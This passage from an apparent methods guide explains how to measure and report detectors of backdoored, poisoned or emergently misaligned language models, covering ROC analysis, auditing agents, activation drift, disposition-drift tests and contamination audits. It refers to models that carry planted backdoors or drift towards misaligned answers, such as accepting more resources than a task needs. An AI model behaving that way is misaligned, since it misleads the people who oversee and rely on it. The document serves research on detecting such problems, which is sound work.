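where *Q*₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*).

With an AUC of 0.92 from 20 planted and 60 clean models, *Q*₁ is 0.852, *Q*₂ is 0.882, and the standard error is 0.043. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side would extend above 1, which is impossible for an AUC, so it is better to calculate the interval on the log-odds scale, which gives 0.78 to 0.97. If the scores are normal with equal spread, these limits correspond to detection rates of 30% and 86% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

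The formula assumes a particular shape for the score distribution. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, a direct calculation gives a standard error of about 0.034, so 0.043 is somewhat conservative here.

Training more clean models does little to make the AUC estimate more precise in this example. With 120 of them, the standard error from the formula stays at 0.043, while doubling the planted models to 40 reduces it to 0.031. But the tester needs more clean models to measure detection at a low false-positive rate, so the right balance depends on which of the two measures matters for the decision.

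### Detectors that give only a verdict

An auditing agent may output only a yes or no on whether a model has a problem. The tester then has no threshold to vary, so the agent's detection rate and false-positive rate give a single point on the ROC plot.

If the scores behind the verdicts were normal with equal spread, this point would be enough to calculate d′. With a detection rate *H* and a false-positive rate *F*,

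d′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A second quantity, the criterion, measures how much evidence the detector needs before it flags something:

*c* = −½ × (Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)).

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) uses dose-response curves and ROC analysis to study how well language models find contradictions planted between distant sections of a document. Fukui split each document among five agents that could not see each other's sections. Newer Anthropic models missed fewer contradictions than older ones, but they also raised more false alarms on documents without any. Fukui concludes that the newer models had mainly become more likely to report a problem, whether or not one existed, which moves a detector along its ROC curve without raising the curve. Hit rates alone would have made them look like better detectors. Fukui chose this analysis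 after seeing the data, so the finding needs confirmation on new tests.

The calculation fails if either rate is 0% or 100%, because Φ⁻¹ is then infinite. Fukui follows a common practice of adding 0.5 to each count in the two-by-two table, but the result then depends on the sample size. Each model reviewed the study's four clean documents 24 times in all, with four checks per review. If a model raised no false alarms, its corrected false-alarm rate would be 2% when counting reviews and 0.5% when counting checks, and d′ would differ by about 0.5.

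A single point also cannot show whether the assumption of normal scores is right. Suppose an agent flags 15 of 20 planted models and 6 of 60 clean ones. With the correction, d′ is about 1.9 and the AUC about 0.91. Without assuming normal scores, ROC curves with any AUC from 0.675 to 0.975 could pass through the same point. Reporting the two rates without the AUC is safer.

Repeated runs can provide a real score, namely the number of runs in which the agent reports a problem. Suppose one run flags 20% of planted models and 5% of clean ones. If every model of each kind has the same chance of a flag and the runs are independent, 16 runs per model give these results:

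| Runs that must report a problem | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 16 | 97% | 56% |
| At least 2 of 16 | 86% | 19% |
| At least 3 of 16 | 65% | 4% |
| At least 4 of 16 | 40% | 0.7% |

Requiring reports in three of 16 runs raises the detection rate from 20% to 65%, at about the same false-positive rate as a single run. The gain may be smaller in practice because real models will differ from one another, and a clean model that misleads the agent in one run may do so in every run.

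The agent's rule for reporting a problem must also work for clean models. In *AuditBench*, the agent succeeds by guessing the planted behaviour. A clean model has no planted behaviour, so this rule could never produce a false positive. The agent would instead have to state whether it believes the model has any hidden problem.

The tester can also ask the agent how confident it is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and use the answer as a score. This takes only one run per model. The scores do not have to be accurate probabilities, since the ROC curve uses only their order, but they do have to vary. If the agent answers 90 for nearly every model, most pairs of models are tied and the curve has little more detail than the original verdict.

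## Comparing detectors and reporting the result

The result of comparing two detectors can depend on which models each was tested on, how many false alarms each was allowed, and which point on their curves the tester compares.

### The same models and the same false-positive rate

Both detectors should run on the same models, because some models are easier to catch than others even at the same dose. Detector C caught 10 of 20 models at a strength of 10%. Suppose another detector, E, catches 16 of the same 20.

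| | E flags the model | E does not flag the model |
|---|---|---|
| C flags the model | 10 | 0 |
| C does not flag the model | 6 | 4 |

Only the six models on which the detectors disagree help decide which detector is better. If C and E were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either, and all six would favour the same detector only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). This calculation is McNemar's exact test. If the detectors had caught 10 and 16 models from separate sets of 20, the usual test for separate groups would give a probability of about 10%.

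Sharing models also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of E's 30-point lead is about 10 percentage points with shared models, compared with 14 with separate sets of models. With separate sets, each detector would need about 39 models, or 78 in all, to match the precision of 20 shared models.

The totals alone do not show which models each detector caught. They could still be 10 and 16 if E had caught eight models that C missed and C had caught two that E missed. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. With that split, the two detectors together would catch 18 of the 20 models, so using both might be worth the extra false alarms.

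The tester should also compare the detectors at the same false-positive rate, because a detector's S50 depends on its threshold. The tester should set both thresholds using the same calibration models and target rate, then report how many clean test models each detector flags. If one detector gives only verdicts, the tester can adjust the other's threshold to match the first detector's false-positive rate.

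The detectors should also have comparable budgets, because an auditing agent with 16 runs per model is a different detector from the same agent with one run.

### S50, S95 or one required strength

| Question | Summary | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which detector is more sensitive in general? | Ratio of the S50s | Similar slopes and ceilings |
| How strong must a signal be before the detector rarely misses it? | S95 | A ceiling above 95% and models near that strength |
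| Is the detector good enough for a known threat? | Detection rate at the required strength | Many replicates at that strength |

S50 is usually the most precise of the three for a given number of models. If two detectors' curves have the same floor, ceiling and slope on a logarithmic dose scale, the ratio of their S50s is also the ratio of the doses they need to reach any given detection rate. For example, a detector with half the S50 needs half the dose. Pharmacologists call this ratio relative potency.

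When the slopes differ, no single ratio describes how two detectors compare. Detector A has a lower S50 than B (5% versus 10%), but B has a lower S95 (about 20% versus 27%), because their curves cross at about 16%. A report on these two should show both curves in full. If a laboratory cares only about backdoors planted at 10%, it can ignore the crossing and choose A.

S95 matters most to someone who wants reassurance from a negative result. But intervals as wide as detector C's (27% to 99%) will seldom show which of two detectors has the lower S95.

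Another way to summarise a test is to report the smallest change it would probably detect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asks models the same questions before and after a change in their training, such as whether they would accept more resources than a task needs. Kaplan's "minimum detectable drift" is the change in the share of acceptable answers that the test would detect 80% of the time. It is like an S80, but it measures a change in behaviour instead of a dose. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. For a 95% chance of detection, the change would have to be 3.6 standard errors.

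This figure depends on the model as well as the test. Qwen3.5-9B gave acceptable answers to about 95% of the questions on self-interest when it could reason first. Its answers varied little, and the test could detect a shift as small as about 3 points. The smallest detectable shift was about 6.5 to 11 points when reasoning was switched off or when the same questions were given to Llama 3.1 8B.

### Do activations reveal bad training earlier than answers do?

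An experiment from 2026, which its author calls exploratory, compared two ways of detecting harmful training data. The author fine-tuned adapters for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice that was 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% bad. Training on bad medical advice can cause emergent misalignment, so the author looked for the lowest dose at which signs of it appeared.

The internal measure was activation drift. The experimenter gave the same prompts to each model and to a reference model tuned only on good advice, then calculated the cosine distance between their activations at layer 12. Cosine distance measures how much two vectors differ in direction. At a dose of 5%, the drift was 28% of its value at a dose of 100%, and at a dose of 10% it was 45%.

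For the external measure, language models judged the answers to open-ended questions. The judges flagged a meaningful share of answers only at a dose of 100%. The experimenter then had Claude improve the questions in an automated loop, which scored each prompt in a set of 20 by the lowest dose at which two judges both rated the answer at least 10 points worse than the reference model's. The average dose fell from about 91% to about 76% in the best round. With the improved prompts, the judges began to flag models at a dose of 50%, although an existing set of questions about deception still exposed more misalignment in the 8B model.

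Based on these results, the experimenter advises auditors not to rely on behavioural tests alone for low doses. That is sensible, but the results do not establish that activation drift is the more sensitive detector. Drift is a distance, so a tester needs a threshold to turn it into a detection rate. To set that threshold, the tester has to know how far apart two harmless models usually are.

The reference model was a good choice because it was also fine-tuned on medical advice. But the experiment reports no false-positive rate across several such models. Two models trained on good advice with different seeds would also be some distance apart, and nobody knows whether that distance would be close to zero or close to 28% of the full drift. The next table shows how much this matters, assuming normally distributed drift with the same spread for harmless and poisoned models, and a false-positive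 rate of 5%.

| Drift of harmless models: average and standard deviation, as shares of full drift | Threshold | Detection at a 5% dose | Detection at a 10% dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 3% | 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 20% and 5% | 28% | 48% | Almost 100% |
| 25% and 12% | 45% | 8% | 51% |

All three rows are consistent with the reported drift of 28% and 45%, but activation drift is an excellent detector at a dose of 5% in the first row and almost useless at the same dose in the last.

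The comparison was also uneven, because any movement in the activations counts towards drift, while an answer counts only if a judge finds it bad enough to flag. A fairer comparison would use the judges' average score for each model and set the threshold for that score on the same harmless models.

The 50% figure for the improved prompts could be too high. The loop favoured prompts that exposed poisoned models, so the prompts need to be tested on models that weren't used to choose them. The scoring rule also took the lowest dose at which an answer looked bad, which gave every prompt several chances to succeed by luck.

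### What better-controlled studies found

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers monitored one feature of the model's activations, called the "toxic persona" because it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. In models trained on 6,000 examples, the feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the score for misaligned answers was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad in training on health advice, and when 75% were bad in training on computer code.

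Wang and colleagues also trained models on correct answers in the same subjects, and the change in the feature perfectly separated these models from the misaligned ones. This comparison is much closer to a test of detection, but they had chosen the feature partly because it rose in misaligned models. The comparison also covers only models trained entirely on good or bad data. To count as a detection, the rise at 5% bad data would have to exceed the normal variation among the good-data models. Their behavioural judge counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers as misaligned, not those expressing a desire for more power, so a broader judge might have detected misalignment at a lower dose.

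Kaplan's study used medical advice from the same public collection as the exploratory experiment. It held the number of examples and the amount of training constant, and used a second seed at some doses to measure how much the internal readings vary between training runs. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in Qwen3.5-9B's acceptable answers about self-interest, compared with a model tuned only on good advice.

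| Share of bad advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The internal readings moved steadily with the dose. Kaplan took them with reasoning off, and the answers given in that setting agreed closely with them. Activations seem to show the problem at far lower doses than the answers given after reasoning do, but much of that apparent advantage in this model came from comparing two different settings.

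The result also depends on the choice of questions. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although self-interest shifted clearly. With new questions on self-interest, Llama 3.1 8B dropped 19 points at a dose of 75%. The judges in the exploratory experiment may have found little at intermediate doses because their questions were too general.

The size of a drift is also a poor guide to whether it is harmful. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), whose code Kaplan used for the internal readings, describes an experiment in which four models learned either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In the Llama and Qwen models, harmless training produced 72% and 65% as much drift as dangerous training. After harmless training, at most 0.46% of answers were misaligned,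 compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. The paper measures drift from the model before fine-tuning, so these figures include changes that a good-advice reference would remove. The noise in the medical experiment could therefore be much smaller.

A monitor trained to predict misalignment from the drift did much better than its size alone would suggest, with 6.2% misses and 0.9% false positives. Six misses at that rate imply about 97 misaligned cases. There were only 24 training runs, so the cases must be checkpoints, many from the same run, which makes the rates less certain than they look. According to Kaplan, the method detects significant drift at about the same point in training as the answers become measurably misaligned. That does not support a general claim that activations reveal misalignment earlier than answers do.

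### The models that would settle it

The medical experiment would benefit most from more models trained only on good advice, each with its own seed and selection of examples. Nineteen would be a good start. If 5% bad advice had no effect on drift, the model trained on it would have a 1 in 20 chance of drifting further from the reference than all nineteen. If several of the nineteen drifted further than that model, activation drift could not reliably detect a 5% dose at a low false-positive rate.

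A full comparison might use 100 good-advice models, 40 to set the thresholds and 60 to test them, along with 12 models at each of five doses. The tester would run both detectors on every model and compare their S50s at the same false-positive rate. The tester should also train a few more clean models with some examples replaced by good advice in a different style, because the bad answers may also differ in tone or length.

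*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a smaller version of this control. It counts a rise in misaligned answers only if the rise is statistically significant and exceeds what harmless fine-tuning produces in the same model. The threshold is the average shift across a small panel of harmlessly tuned models, plus a margin.

### Measure the rule that will be used

A test's measurement can be sensitive even when its rule for reporting a problem is not. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) measured the sensitivity of both for an audit of benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. The audit compares a model's accuracy on each published question with its accuracy on two rewritten versions that keep the same numbers and answer. A model that has memorised the published wording should be more accurate on the published version.

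The primary interval is a confidence interval for this advantage. Because the rewritten questions may simply be harder, Opoku and Banahene wrote control questions that had never been public, measured the same difference on those, and added a margin of 2 percentage points. Under their full claim rule, they report contamination only if the primary interval and a second interval, adjusted for the controls, both exclude zero.

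They then planted advantages of known size in their data by resampling the results of real models and changing some of the scores, without training any new models. Each figure in the table comes from 4,000 simulated audits of 200 questions, with 60 control questions for GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 40 for ARC (science questions).

| Planted advantage | GSM8K: primary interval | GSM8K: full claim rule | ARC: primary interval | ARC: full claim rule |
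|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 53% | 0% | 84% | 2% |
| 10 points | 96% | 5% | 100% | 11% |
| 15 points | 100% | 23% | 100% | 34% |
| 20 points | 100% | 58% | 100% | 64% |

For GSM8K, the primary interval detects half of the planted advantages when they are just under 5 points, while the claim rule detects half only at about 19 points. The gap arises because the adjusted interval extends an average of about 17 points on either side of its estimate. An advantage of 10 points usually falls well inside that margin.

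This does not make the primary interval the better detector, because it cannot distinguish memorisation from a harder rewrite and the two rules have different false-positive rates. The claim rule flagged at most 0.4% of audits with no planted advantage. The same strictness makes it less sensitive, but larger samples would increase its sensitivity. With 800 audited questions and 200 controls, it would detect a ten-point advantage in 58% of GSM8K audits and 87% of ARC audits.

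The detection rate of the claim rule changes the meaning of a null result. Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on both benchmarks, and the rule flagged none of the ten combinations. Suppose all ten had an advantage of 10 points. If the audits were independent, the chance of no flags would still be

0.95⁵ × 0.89⁵ ≈ 43%.

They recommend that every audit report the detection rate of its own claim rule. The primary intervals are more informative here because they limit the advantage to about 10 points or less for eight of the ten combinations.

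Even these limits apply only to the advantage that the audit measures. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions, with four seeds each. Relative to questions left out of training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the published wording and 19 points on rewrites that were not in the training data. The audit measures only the difference between these two gains, about 6 points. On ARC, where the rewrites kept the original answer options, one model gained 49 points from the leak but showed no advantage on the published wording over the rewrites. A simulated ten-point advantage therefore corresponds to a much larger amount of real contamination, and some contamination would never produce such an advantage.

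A report of a null result should give the largest problem that the test could plausibly have missed and the conditions under which that limit applies. For Kaplan's model with 75% bad advice and reasoning on, the interval for the shift runs from −3.2 to +1.4 points. This is good evidence against a large shift in those answers, but the same model shifted by 30 points with reasoning off.

### A reporting checklist

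| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Strength | The scale, the levels, the number of planted examples, and the realised strength of each model |
| Replicates | The number at each level and what varied between them, such as seed, data draw and trigger |
| Clean models | How the tester prepared them, how many there were, and how many the detector flagged in each group |
| Threshold | Its value, which models the tester used to set it, and whether this happened before the test |
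| Raw counts | Models flagged and models tested at every strength, and the paired table if there are two detectors |
| Fitted curve | The formula, the floor and ceiling, and S50 and S95 with intervals, or the reason for leaving one out |
| ROC curves | One for each strength and kind of signal, with the detection rate at the intended false-positive rate |
| Exclusions | Every model left out, the reason, when the tester made the decision, and the result with those models included |

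The report should also describe the exact rule that turns scores or repeated runs into a verdict. If possible, the tester should publish every model's score so readers can redraw the curves at another threshold. Publishing the models themselves would let others run a new detector on them and make a paired comparison.

Opoku and Banahene give a good example of how to report an exclusion. Before one experiment on ARC, they required the leaked questions to gain at least 5 points over the others, as proof that the planting had worked. The leaked questions lost 22 points instead, because the training had taught the model to favour the first answer option. Opoku and Banahene drew no conclusion about contamination from that run, but they published it in full with the reason it failed. They also disclosed that their next attempt broke their own rule against further ARC studies, so readers can decide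 how much to trust it.

The results for detector C, with 20 models at each of five strengths and 60 clean models, can fit into one sentence:

> At a threshold fixed in advance, detector C flagged 1, 4, 10, 16 and 19 of 20 independently trained models at poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, respectively. It flagged none of 60 matched clean models, which puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false positive rate at 4.9%. The estimated S50 is 10% (95% interval 7.6% to 13.2%), and the estimated S95 is about 42% (95% interval 27% to 99%) if the curve has no ceiling below 100%.

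The same results could also produce this sentence:

> Detector C reliably finds backdoored models, with a detection rate of 95% and no false positives.

Both numbers in the second sentence come from the data, but the 95% is the result at the highest strength only. It represents 19 detections out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 75%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the detector missed half of the models. "No false positives" means that the detector flagged none of the 60 clean models in the test. A detector that flags one clean model in 25 would also flag none of the 60 about 9% of the time.
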